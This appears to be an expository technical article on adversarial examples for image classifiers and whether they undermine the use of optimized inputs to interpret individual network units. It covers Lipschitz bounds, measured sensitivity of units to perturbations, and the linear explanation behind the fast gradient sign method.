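# Adversarial examples as evidence against local smoothness of trained network units

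## What is inferred from an optimized input, and where does smoothness come in?

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model, usually an image, that somebody has altered very slightly in a way chosen to change the model's output as much as possible. An altered photograph of a school bus looks the same as the original to a person, but the network labels it an ostrich. Such images matter for interpretability, the effort to work out what the parts of a trained network do. Researchers in that field often describe a part of a vision network by a synthetic image that excites it strongly. Those who do this tend to expect the same part to respond to photographs that resemble the synthetic image. That expectation assumes that similar images produce similar responses, and adversarial examples look like direct evidence that they often do not.

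### Units and the images that excite them

An image classifier passes pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, through a series of layers, each of which computes many numbers from the previous layer's output. A *unit* is any part of the network that outputs a single number for a given image, and that number is the unit's *activation*. A unit can be a single neuron or a channel of a convolutional network, which applies one small filter at every position in the image. A channel's activation can be its output at one position or its average over all positions. The score that the network computes for each class (such as "ostrich" or "bell pepper"), before the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, is also a unit. Each unit is a function $f:[0,1]^n\to\mathbb{R}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values, which is 150,528 for a color image 224 pixels on each side.

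Channel 143 in mixed4a, a middle layer of GoogLeNet, can serve as an example throughout. GoogLeNet is a Google classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) synthesized an image to activate this unit. The image contains eyes and downward-curving edges, and a viewer would probably guess that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads.

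The procedure behind the image is *activation maximization*, which Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They looked for

$$x^*=\arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} f(x),$$

the image of fixed overall magnitude $\rho$ with the highest activation. They started from noise, drawing each pixel value at random between 0 and 1. Then they computed the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, moved the image a little in that direction, rescaled it to the average magnitude of the images in the dataset, and repeated this until the activation stopped growing by much. Leaving out the rescaling, each step is

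$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\eta\,\nabla f(x_t),$$

with step size $\eta$. As Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, this closely resembles ordinary training, except that the network's weights stay frozen and the image changes. The image that comes out is the *optimized input*.

On large networks, maximizing $f(x)$ alone often produces uninterpretable noise, so most versions add a regularizer, a term $R(x)$ that penalizes unwanted images, and maximize $f(x)-R(x)$. Random transformations serve the same purpose. For most of their GoogLeNet images, Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps, and at each step they shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to five degrees and rescaled it by up to 5%, among other changes. Only patterns that survived these transformations could build up.

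The method remains in use. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations in terms of features, only a few of which are active at once. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the method is appealing partly because it takes less computation than searching a large set of photographs for the ones that excite each unit.

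### What researchers hoped to learn

Erhan and colleagues reasoned that the pattern that activates a unit most "could be a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". They ran the procedure from nine random starting images per unit, and were surprised and encouraged that most runs ended at roughly the same pattern, as if the activation had a single peak in the space of images. But they used small images, handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and natural patches of 12 by 12. With patches of 20 by 20, the runs no longer agreed, and they doubted that a simple description of a higher-layer unit would hold for larger images.

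Olah and colleagues were more hopeful, writing that optimization can help us "understand what a model is really looking for" because it separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely accompanies the cause. If a photograph of a bird on a branch activates a unit, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch, and an image built from scratch might show which. They also expected that feature visualization alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) collects statements of this kind in an appendix, along with some from critics. Among the critics, Leavitt and Morcos warned in 2020 that such pictures encourage people to assume, without checking, that they represent the neuron's behavior.

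### The inference in steps

Geirhos and colleagues argue that someone who understands a unit should be able to predict its activation on new images, including those that resemble the optimized input.

1. The optimized input $x^*$ activates the unit strongly.
2. The unit's activation changes little over small distances between images.
3. A given natural image, meaning a photograph like those in the training or test set, lies close to $x^*$.
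4. So the unit responds strongly to that natural image.

The first optimized input for unit 143 suggests that photographs of dogs' heads will activate it. To check this, Olah and colleagues synthesized several images at once, with an added term that pushed the images to differ from each other. Some of these had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upward, so the common element seemed to be the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit broadly agreed with this, but they included one of a spoon whose color and texture resembled dog fur. The prediction that images close to the optimized input would activate the unit therefore worked reasonably well when "close" meant "similar in texture", but rather badly when it meant "shows the same object".

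The conclusion follows only if steps 2 and 3 use the same measure of distance. One possible measure is how similar two inputs look to a person, but the literature on adversarial examples nearly always uses distance in pixel values.

### Measuring small changes

Write $\delta$ for the difference between two images, one number per pixel value. Its size has two standard measures, the sup norm and the Euclidean norm:

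$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2}.$$

The sup norm is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm accumulates changes over the whole image. The two norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Digital images often use only 8 bits per value, which discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). Shifting all 150,528 values by 1/255 gives a sup norm of about 0.004 and a Euclidean norm of about 1.5, while switching one value from 0 to 1 gives 1 on both.

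An *adversarial perturbation* of a unit at image $x$ is a change that moves the activation as far as possible within a limit $\varepsilon$, the *perturbation size*:

$$\delta_{\text{adv}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|.$$

The image $x+\delta_{\text{adv}}$ is then the adversarial example. Finding the exact maximum is generally too hard, so researchers settle for a good approximation, usually by way of the gradient

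$$\nabla f(x)=\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1},\dots,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}\right),$$

which gives the rate at which the activation rises with each pixel value. For small enough changes, $f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$.

The *global Lipschitz constant* is the steepest average slope between any two inputs whatever:

$$L=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

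*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) gives the standard link between the Lipschitz constant $L$ and the gradient. For a differentiable function on a convex set of inputs, with the Euclidean norm, $L$ equals the largest value of $\|\nabla f(x)\|_2$. With the sup norm, $L$ equals the largest sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, a case of the general rule in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022).

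A steep slope somewhere in the space of all possible images, most of which look like static, may have no bearing on photographs. Hence the *local Lipschitz constant*, which *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) defines relative to one chosen input $x_0$. For a region of radius $\varepsilon$ it is

$$L(x_0,\varepsilon)=\sup_{0<\|x-x_0\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{|f(x)-f(x_0)|}{\|x-x_0\|}.$$

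Some researchers compare every pair of points in the region, which can only give the same number or a larger one.

Step 2 now has an exact form. For any image $x$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of the optimized input,

$$f(x)\ \ge\ f(x^*)-L(x^*,\varepsilon)\,\|x-x^*\|.$$

Suppose the optimized input drives a unit to an activation of 10. If the local Lipschitz constant is 2, every image within a distance of 3 gets an activation of at least 4, provided the constant holds over that whole distance. If the constant is 200, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero at a distance of 0.05, although the activation itself may well stay high beyond that point.

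Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because knowing where a function reaches its maximum reveals very little about the rest of it. Geirhos and colleagues prove this with two simple functions that share the same lowest and highest points. One stays at its minimum until halfway between the two points and then climbs; the other climbs at once, reaches its maximum halfway and stays there. At the midpoint they differ by their entire range, yet someone who had seen only the two extreme points could not tell them apart. A neural network can represent either one exactly. Knowing the Lipschitz constant does not help if it is at least twice the average slope between the extreme points. Their theorem concerns predictions for any input, which is more than steps 1 to 4 require, and they leave open how often ordinarily trained networks resemble these counterexamples.

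### The objection from adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported evidence that seems to contradict step 2. They observed that earlier arguments about deep networks assumed that every image within some small radius of a training image would get the correct class with high probability. They tested this by searching for the smallest change $r$, in Euclidean norm, that made a classifier assign a label they had chosen while all pixel values stayed between 0 and 1. For every network and every image they tried, they found a misclassified image that was hard to tell from the original. They made AlexNet, an influential ImageNet classifier of the time, label a range of images it had recognized correctly as ostriches, with a typical change per pixel value of about 0.0065, less than two steps on the 8-bit scale.

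They argued that looking at the images that excite a unit most gives some insight into its behavior on a particular subset of inputs but leaves the rest of its domain unexplained, and that odd behavior turns up near almost every data point. For unit 143, the worry is that if a change too small to see can greatly alter its activation, then a photograph of a spaniel, which differs from the optimized input far more than that, could produce almost any activation, even if it resembles that input.

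The objection is strong against the guarantee in the inequality above, but it goes beyond the experiment in two respects. First, a flipped label shows that one class score overtook another, but not how far a unit in a middle layer moved, which has to be measured separately. Second, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the most damaging change they could find, whereas the difference between two photographs doesn't come from such a search.

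### Three meanings of "smooth"

It is also unclear what adversarial examples are evidence of. Szegedy and colleagues described the mappings that networks learn as "fairly discontinuous". A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the same phenomenon on networks being too linear, yet linear functions are smooth. Both descriptions can be apt because smoothness in this literature is a "broad, vague, catch all term", as Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020) write in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*. At least three of its meanings matter for optimized inputs.

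A function can be smooth in having a small slope, that is, a small Lipschitz constant. This is the sense that the inequality needs.

A function can also be smooth in that its slope changes slowly. *Local linearity* means that the gradient stays nearly the same throughout a small region, so the error $|f(x+\delta)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta|$ stays small, however large the gradient is. Many vision networks consist of piecewise-linear parts such as the ReLU, which outputs the larger of zero and its input. Such a network divides the space of images into *linear regions*, and within each region a unit computes one fixed linear function plus a constant. The gradient is therefore constant within a region, though it can be very large. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) explains that the local Lipschitz constant there is the gradient's length.

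In the remaining sense, a function is smooth if high-frequency waves, which oscillate rapidly, contribute little when the function is written as a sum of waves across the input space. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) distinguishes these frequencies from those within an image. A unit could respond to fur, a fine, high-frequency pattern in an image, while its activation varied only gradually from one image to the next.

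Functions of one variable show how these senses differ. The line $f(x)=1000x$ is very steep, but its slope never changes and it does not oscillate. The wave $f(x)=0.001\sin(1000x)$ never has a slope above 1, yet it switches between rising and falling about every 0.003. A zigzag that turns every 0.05 is linear along each leg but oscillates over the whole interval from 0 to 1. Adversarial examples are direct evidence of large slopes, but determining whether the slope also changes quickly or the function oscillates requires other measurements.

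Researchers have reasons to expect training to favor smooth or simple functions, mostly in the sense of low frequency. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) found that networks learn the slowly varying parts of a target function before the rapidly varying ones. Rosca and colleagues add that stopping training early, penalizing large weights and training on altered copies of images also encourage smoothness. None of this limits the slope, since a low-frequency wave is steep if its amplitude is large enough. Fridovich-Keil measured the frequency bias in classifiers trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On CIFAR-10, changes to training that raised test accuracy tended to produce functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near examples from each class.

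## How far can a tiny input change move a single unit?

Few researchers have directly measured how far a tiny input change can move a single unit, because most work on adversarial examples reports how often the predicted label changes. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that small perturbations moved units near the output of a standard ImageNet classifier by more than ten times their usual variation across photographs. Most of the other evidence is indirect. Researchers typically perturb an image to change its predicted label, then record how the units' activations changed.

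The perturbation that best changes the label may not move a particular unit the most. The recorded change is therefore only a lower bound on the unit's *swing* $s(x,\varepsilon)$, the change in activation under an adversarial perturbation aimed at that unit. Dividing the swing by $\varepsilon$ gives a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant $L(x,\varepsilon)$.

### An upper limit from the weights

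The original discovery of adversarial examples concerned class outputs. Szegedy and colleagues also showed that the effect of a change depends heavily on its direction. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel caused errors on every training image, while random noise averaging 0.1 per pixel caused none.

To see how such small changes could have such large effects, they calculated how far each layer of AlexNet can amplify a difference between two inputs. A layer with weight matrix $W$ and biases $b$ outputs $\max(0,Wx+b)$. The ReLU never increases a difference, so for any change $r$ in the layer's input,

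$$\|\max(0,Wx+b)-\max(0,W(x+r)+b)\|\le\|Wr\|\le\|W\|\,\|r\|,$$

where $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. This factor came to 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers that follow.

Because the layers act one after another, their factors multiply. Leaving aside AlexNet's normalization layers, the product is about 16,000 after the last convolutional layer and 790,000 at the class scores. No single unit can move further than its whole layer does, so these figures also limit individual units, though very loosely. The typical change that made AlexNet classify a photograph as an ostrich had a Euclidean norm of about 2.5, and the product would allow the class scores to move by about 2 million in response. To move that far, the difference leaving each layer would have to point exactly in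 the direction that the next layer stretches most, with no ReLU cutting any of it off. Szegedy and colleagues stressed that large bounds don't show that adversarial examples exist, although small ones would rule them out.

### Moving a whole layer

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, targeted hidden neurons instead of labels. They took two photographs, a source $x_s$ and a guide $x_g$, usually of unrelated things. They then looked for an image that was nearly identical to the source but produced the guide's activations in a chosen layer $k$:

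$$\min_x\|\phi_k(x)-\phi_k(x_g)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-x_s\|_\infty<\varepsilon,$$

where $\phi_k(x)$ lists the activations of all the units in that layer.

The main experiments used CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, and targeted FC7, the layer of 4,096 units just before the class scores. Changes of at most 10/255 per pixel value reduced the distance to the guide's activations to 12% of its original value on average, which leaves about 1.4% of the squared distance. In 71 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, the altered image had the same three nearest neighbors in FC7 as the guide, although a person would see only the source.

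Taken together, the units of FC7 moved nearly as far as they would between two different photographs. This is strong evidence that imperceptible changes can move many units across much of their natural range. It is weaker evidence about any one unit, because the distance sums over the whole layer and the units with the largest activations dominate it. It also doesn't show how far beyond that range a unit could move, because the target was always the activation pattern of a real photograph.

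Early layers were much harder to move. In the second convolutional layer, the same limit of 10/255 left 66% of the distance to the guide, and a limit of 25/255 left 45%. Sabour and colleagues repeated the experiment on networks with random weights and found a similar contrast between early and late layers. When the random weight matrices were orthonormal, which means they preserve lengths as far as their shape allows, the remaining distance in FC7 was again 12%. So at least part of the sensitivity of late layers seems to come from the architecture rather than from training.

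### How the change grows from layer to layer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, tracked the growth layer by layer. For each channel, they summed the absolute changes in activation at all positions, divided by the sum of the channel's absolute activations on the clean image, and averaged over images. A ratio of 1 means the total change is as large as the total original activation.

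They used VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly follows the gradient and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds the size limit. The attack was designed to change the predicted label, not the activation of any particular channel. They compared a standard network with a *robust network*, which was trained to keep its output stable under such perturbations. Its training method was *adversarial training*, in which the network also learns from adversarial examples. The ratios for the last four convolutional layers, before the ReLU, were as follows.

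| Layer | Standard, ε = 1/255 | Standard, ε = 8/255 | Robust, ε = 1/255 | Robust, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 1.18 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 1.42 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 1.54 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| 13 | 1.08 | 1.88 | 0.11 | 0.66 |

In the standard network, a one-step change on the 8-bit scale grew by roughly 30% to 40% per layer relative to the activations, until it was as large as the activations in the last layer. This growth is far below what the weight bounds allow, but it compounds quickly over a dozen layers. The effect of random noise in the same network instead peaked at the third layer, dropped suddenly, and then began to rise again.

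If a unit were exactly linear and the perturbation kept its direction, a perturbation eight times as large would produce eight times the change. The ratios in the table rose by a factor of about six to seven in the robust network, but only about two in the standard one. This suggests that the standard network's units stop behaving linearly before the perturbation reaches 8/255, although PGD may also have found a different direction at the larger size.

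Zhang and colleagues found much higher ratios after each ReLU, up to about 20 in layer 12, and concluded that ReLUs amplify the error. But a ReLU cannot increase a difference, as the inequality above shows. It can raise the ratio by setting most of a channel's clean activations to zero, which shrinks the denominator. If a channel is almost inactive on a photograph, even slight activity after the input change will produce an enormous ratio. The ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether a change is large for that unit.

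### Which units move, and in which direction

When an attack aims to change the label, the units that change most tend to be those associated with the classes involved. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019) first showed this for class outputs in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*. They removed the perturbation from one small square of the image at a time and recorded how the scores changed. In some squares the perturbation mainly lowered the true class's score, in others it mainly raised the target class's score, and in others it did both.

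They then looked at ResNet-152, a much deeper network. When they perturbed pictures of table lamps so that the network labeled them as studio couches, channels in a late layer that normally respond to lamps became less active, and channels that respond to sofas became more active. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, found the same pattern on average in five robust networks trained on CIFAR-10. Successful attacks lowered the activation of the channels most important to the true class and raised that of the channels most important to the predicted class, while the remaining channels barely changed. However, increases and decreases cancel in these averages, so a channel that rose sharply on some images and fell sharply on others would also appear stable.

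For each channel, Xu and colleagues marked the positions where its activation was in its own top 5%. They measured how much an attack changed this map and how well the map matched labeled concepts such as colors, objects and parts of objects. The channels most sensitive to attack usually matched concepts better than randomly chosen ones, especially in late layers. This complicates efforts to describe units, because those with the clearest descriptions may be among the easiest to disturb.

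Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, tested whether descriptions of neurons based on photographs still hold for adversarial images. They made ten adversarial versions of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, each aimed at a different wrong class. For every hidden neuron in the convolutional layers of AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, they compared the 1% of photographs that activated it most with the top 1% of adversarial images. In VGG-16's last pooling layer, neuron 147 responded to birds' heads in photographs. Among the adversarial images, it responded to various objects, most of which the network had mislabeled as birds, but not to actual birds. The more specific a neuron's response to photographs was, the more its response to adversarial images followed the target class instead of the visible content.

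Dong and colleagues concluded from this that such neurons don't truly detect objects. I think the experiment shows only that an attack can create a mismatch between a neuron's activation and what a person sees. They had aimed each image at the ten classes that the networks considered least likely, so the images pushed toward "bird" looked nothing like birds to begin with. In ordinary photographs, neuron 147 was still a good detector of birds' heads. Adversarial training, with an added penalty for changes in the hidden activations, largely removed the mismatch but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 1 to 5 percentage points.

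### Attacks aimed at one unit

Attacks that target the label or a whole layer can leave most units largely unchanged. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) examined an earlier attack that used a trained generator network to push all the activations in a middle layer of VGG-16 away from their clean values, changing each pixel value by at most 10/255. The attack strongly disrupted one channel, moderately disrupted a handful of others, and left about 83% of the 512 channels largely unaffected.

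They also made optimized inputs for the eight most disrupted channels. All eight showed similar circular textures, as did the perturbation itself. In this case the optimized inputs were informative even about small changes, because they showed what kind of pattern would move those channels when added faintly to a photograph.

Nakka and Alahi then trained a separate generator for each channel. The best of these changed the predicted labels of 84% of images on average across 16 other convolutional networks, compared with 71.5% for the whole-layer attack. Many channels that look stable under a whole-layer attack would therefore probably move under an attack aimed at them individually, but these percentages measure only label changes, so they don't show how far the channels would move.

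Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, approached the problem from the other end. They calculated how far one neuron in the layer before the class scores would have to move, with all the others held fixed, for the label to change. If the true class $y$ leads another class $c$ by $l_y-l_c$, and neuron $i$ feeds into their scores with weights $W_{i,y}$ and $W_{i,c}$, the required change is

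$$\Delta_i=\frac{l_y-l_c}{W_{i,c}-W_{i,y}}.$$

They then searched for a small image perturbation to reproduce the effect of this change. When they chose the neuron that needed the smallest change for each image, they changed the label on 96% of images for a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using perturbations with a Euclidean norm of at most 3. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 0.5, they succeeded on 33%.

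These figures may not show large changes in single neurons, because other neurons can also change during the attack and may account for much of its effect. Some attacks succeeded even when they targeted neurons that hardly vary over the whole dataset and were unlikely ever to reach the required value. *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations* (2024) distinguishes measuring a unit's response to a perturbed image, which shows the effect of the perturbation, from changing the unit itself, which shows how much the network's output depends on it. Only the first is relevant to whether an optimized input predicts the unit's activation.

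### The swing as a share of the unit's normal range

An activation has no natural scale, so a swing of 5 could be trivial for one unit and enormous for another. Guo and colleagues therefore averaged each unit's swing over many photographs and divided by $\sigma$, the standard deviation of its activation on unperturbed photographs:

$$\tilde s(\varepsilon)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,[\,s(x,\varepsilon)\,]}{\sigma}.$$

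Unlike Zhang and colleagues' ratio, this measure doesn't become extremely large when a unit is inactive on one photograph, because the denominator is based on the unit's behavior across all the photographs.

They searched for the input perturbations that most changed the activations of individual units in the layer just before the class scores. For every unit and image, they ran PGD from 100 random starting points, tried to raise and lower the activation separately, and began with twice the permitted perturbation size before shrinking it to the real limit. The average swing in activation was over ten standard deviations in a standard ResNet-50 and much smaller in two robust networks.

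If a unit rarely responds, ordinary photographs can change its activation by ten standard deviations. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on 1% of photographs and 0 on all others. Its standard deviation is then about 1, so a change of ten standard deviations only takes it from 0 to its usual strong response. A more useful yardstick for judging an optimized input would be the gap between the unit's typical activation and its activation on the photographs that activate it most. Figures of either kind are scarce, particularly for channels in middle layers, such as unit 143, and for the features of sparse autoencoders.

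Guo and colleagues made a comparison of this sort in a monkey's brain. They recorded from electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway for recognizing objects, where each recording site can pick up several neurons. Since nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, they trained a network to imitate the sites, attacked the network, showed the resulting images to the monkey, and used its responses to improve the imitation over six days. Because the attacks were computed on an imitation, the measured changes in response are lower bounds on how far such small image changes can move the real sites.

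The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as the units of the standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of the robust networks. A perturbation with a Euclidean norm of about 4 was enough, on average, to make a site respond to an image from its least preferred category as strongly as it normally did to its most preferred one. At a norm of 10, such images drove the sites to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for their most preferred category. Switching one pixel from black to white gives a norm of 1.73, and people detected perturbations of norm 1 no better than chance.

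Guo and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that category preference describes what such neurons do. *A comment on Guo et al* (2022) replies that the visual system can be robust even if individual neurons are not, and that if the monkey still recognized the objects, the results count against the idea that single neurons, or small groups of them, encode categories. Either way, the sites had clear preferences among unperturbed photographs, but a small, carefully chosen change could override them.

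## Why would a nearly linear unit be so sensitive?

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. According to their *linear explanation*, a linear function of very many inputs is sensitive because thousands of tiny input changes can all push its output in the same direction. Their argument starts with a purely linear unit.

### The worst change to a weighted sum

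Let a unit's activation be a weighted sum of the $n$ pixel values, $f(x)=w\cdot x$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes it by

$$w\cdot\delta=\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\delta_i.$$

If no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, each term can contribute at most $\varepsilon|w_i|$, and it does so when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $w_i$. The best perturbation therefore raises every pixel value with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers every one with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$:

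$$\delta^*=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(w),\qquad w\cdot\delta^*=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^n|w_i|.$$

If the average absolute weight is $m$, the activation shifts by $\varepsilon mn$. The limit $\varepsilon$ on the change to each pixel stays the same however many pixels there are, but the total shift grows with their number, $n$. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding a message inside something innocent). The unit responds only to the pattern that lines up with its weights, even if everything else in the image is much stronger.

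The formula for $\delta^*$ does not contain $x$, so a linear unit has the same worst perturbation for every image. If the unit's output varied erratically, the worst perturbation would differ from image to image.

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the shift can grow in proportion to $n$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues corrected this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). Networks usually start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, which keeps activations on a similar scale from layer to layer. If $m$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, $\varepsilon mn$ grows only like $\sqrt n$.

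### An example with 150,528 inputs

Take a color image 224 pixels on each side, so that $n=150{,}528$. Draw the weights independently from a Gaussian distribution and rescale them so that $w$ has a Euclidean length of 1. The average absolute weight is then about $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$, or 0.0021. For a perturbation size of 4/255, about 0.0157, the worst shift is

$$\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|\approx\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}}\approx 0.0157\times 310\approx 4.9.$$

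If a coin toss decides whether each pixel value rises or falls by the same 4/255, most of the contributions cancel, and the shift has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, about 0.016. The random perturbation has the same sup norm and Euclidean norm (6.1) as the earlier one, but the earlier one moves the unit about 310 times as far as the random one typically does. For a 28 by 28 grayscale image, the ratio is only 22.

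A change of 4.9 is large compared with how much the activation normally varies. In the image sets that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used, pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.2. With a random weight vector of length 1, the activation would typically vary by about the same amount from image to image, so the worst perturbation would move it by about 24 standard deviations.

This calculation assumes that the unit is exactly linear over the whole change and that it takes input from the entire image, which many units in early and middle layers do not. It also assumes that every pixel value can change by $\varepsilon$ and stay between 0 and 1. The most important assumption is that the weights are unrelated to what photographs look like.

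Neighboring pixels in real images are strongly correlated, and a trained unit's weights can follow the resulting patterns. In the extreme case where all the weights are equal, the activation is 388 times the average pixel value, and the worst perturbation shifts it by 6.1, which is more than before. But this perturbation just brightens the whole image by 4/255, and ordinary differences in exposure would change the activation much more. So a large sum of absolute weights makes a unit sensitive in absolute terms, but the unit is sensitive relative to its normal range only if its weights overlap little with the patterns along which photographs differ most.

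### Attacking a network in one step

For a unit that isn't linear, the gradient can stand in for the weights. If $f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+\nabla f(x)\cdot\delta$, the reasoning above gives $\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla f(x))$. Goodfellow and colleagues applied this to the training cost $J(\theta,x,y)$, which is high when a network with parameters $\theta$ gives the correct label $y$ a low probability:

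$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

They named this the *fast gradient sign method*. It needs only one gradient per image, whereas Szegedy and colleagues had to run a computationally intensive search. It also works as a rough test of the linear explanation. In a highly nonlinear network, the gradient at the original image would be a poor guide to the loss a distance $\varepsilon$ away, and a single step would often fail to cause a misclassification.

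They tried it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. Two of their models, a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s and a softmax classifier for all ten digits, were linear up to the final conversion into probabilities. The others were maxout networks, whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
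| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Logistic regression misclassified only 1.6% of the unaltered digits but 99% of the altered ones. The method is exact for this model, so this result proves that a model can fail this badly without behaving erratically. The results for maxout networks are weaker evidence, because they show that one step is usually enough to cause an error but not that the networks are linear along that step.

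A change of 0.25 is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits. The arithmetic above also suggests why small images need larger changes. With weights of length 1, a unit with 784 inputs needs an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.22 to shift by 4.9, while a unit with 150,528 inputs needs only 4/255. A change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change GoogLeNet's label for a full-size photograph of a panda.

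Two further experiments fit this explanation. Random noise has an expected effect of zero on any weighted sum, so training on noisy images should do little to protect a network. A maxout network trained with random changes of $\pm\varepsilon$ to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of the adversarial digits, compared with 17.9% for one trained on adversarial examples. The other experiment used a radial basis function network, whose units each respond only near one point and are therefore far from linear. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits.

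Such units generalize poorly, however, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deeper networks from similar units, the networks that resisted perturbation had high error even on their training data. Designers chose units such as the ReLU because nearly linear networks are easy to train, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that the same near-linearity makes these networks sensitive to perturbation.

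### What happens in random networks

Theorists have since proved versions of the argument for nonlinear networks, mostly with random weights, as networks have before training. Their theorems cover networks with one output, whose sign decides between two classes. The same reasoning applies to hidden units in a fully connected random network, because each unit's value before its ReLU is the output of the smaller network that feeds into it.

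Start again with a linear function whose weight vector points in a random direction. In a space of many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given image $x$, so the output is small, about $\|w\|\|x\|/\sqrt n$. But moving the image straight along the weight vector changes the output at a rate of $\|w\|$ per unit of distance. The output therefore reaches zero after a distance of about

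$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}\approx\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt n}.$$

With 150,528 inputs this is 1/388 of the image's own length. The same holds for a nonlinear function if its gradient barely changes on the way, since

$$|f(x+u)-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot u|\le\|u\|\sup_{\|v\|\le\|u\|}\|\nabla f(x+v)-\nabla f(x)\|.$$

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, considered fully connected ReLU networks of fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that, for most random weights, following the gradient in very small steps flips the sign of the output within a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the input dimension. The proof requires the gradient to stay large along the path but allows its direction to change. They also trained small networks to separate odd from even MNIST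 digits, after rescaling each image to a length of 28. For most images, they found an adversarial example a few units away, compared with a value of 1 for $\|x\|/\sqrt n$.

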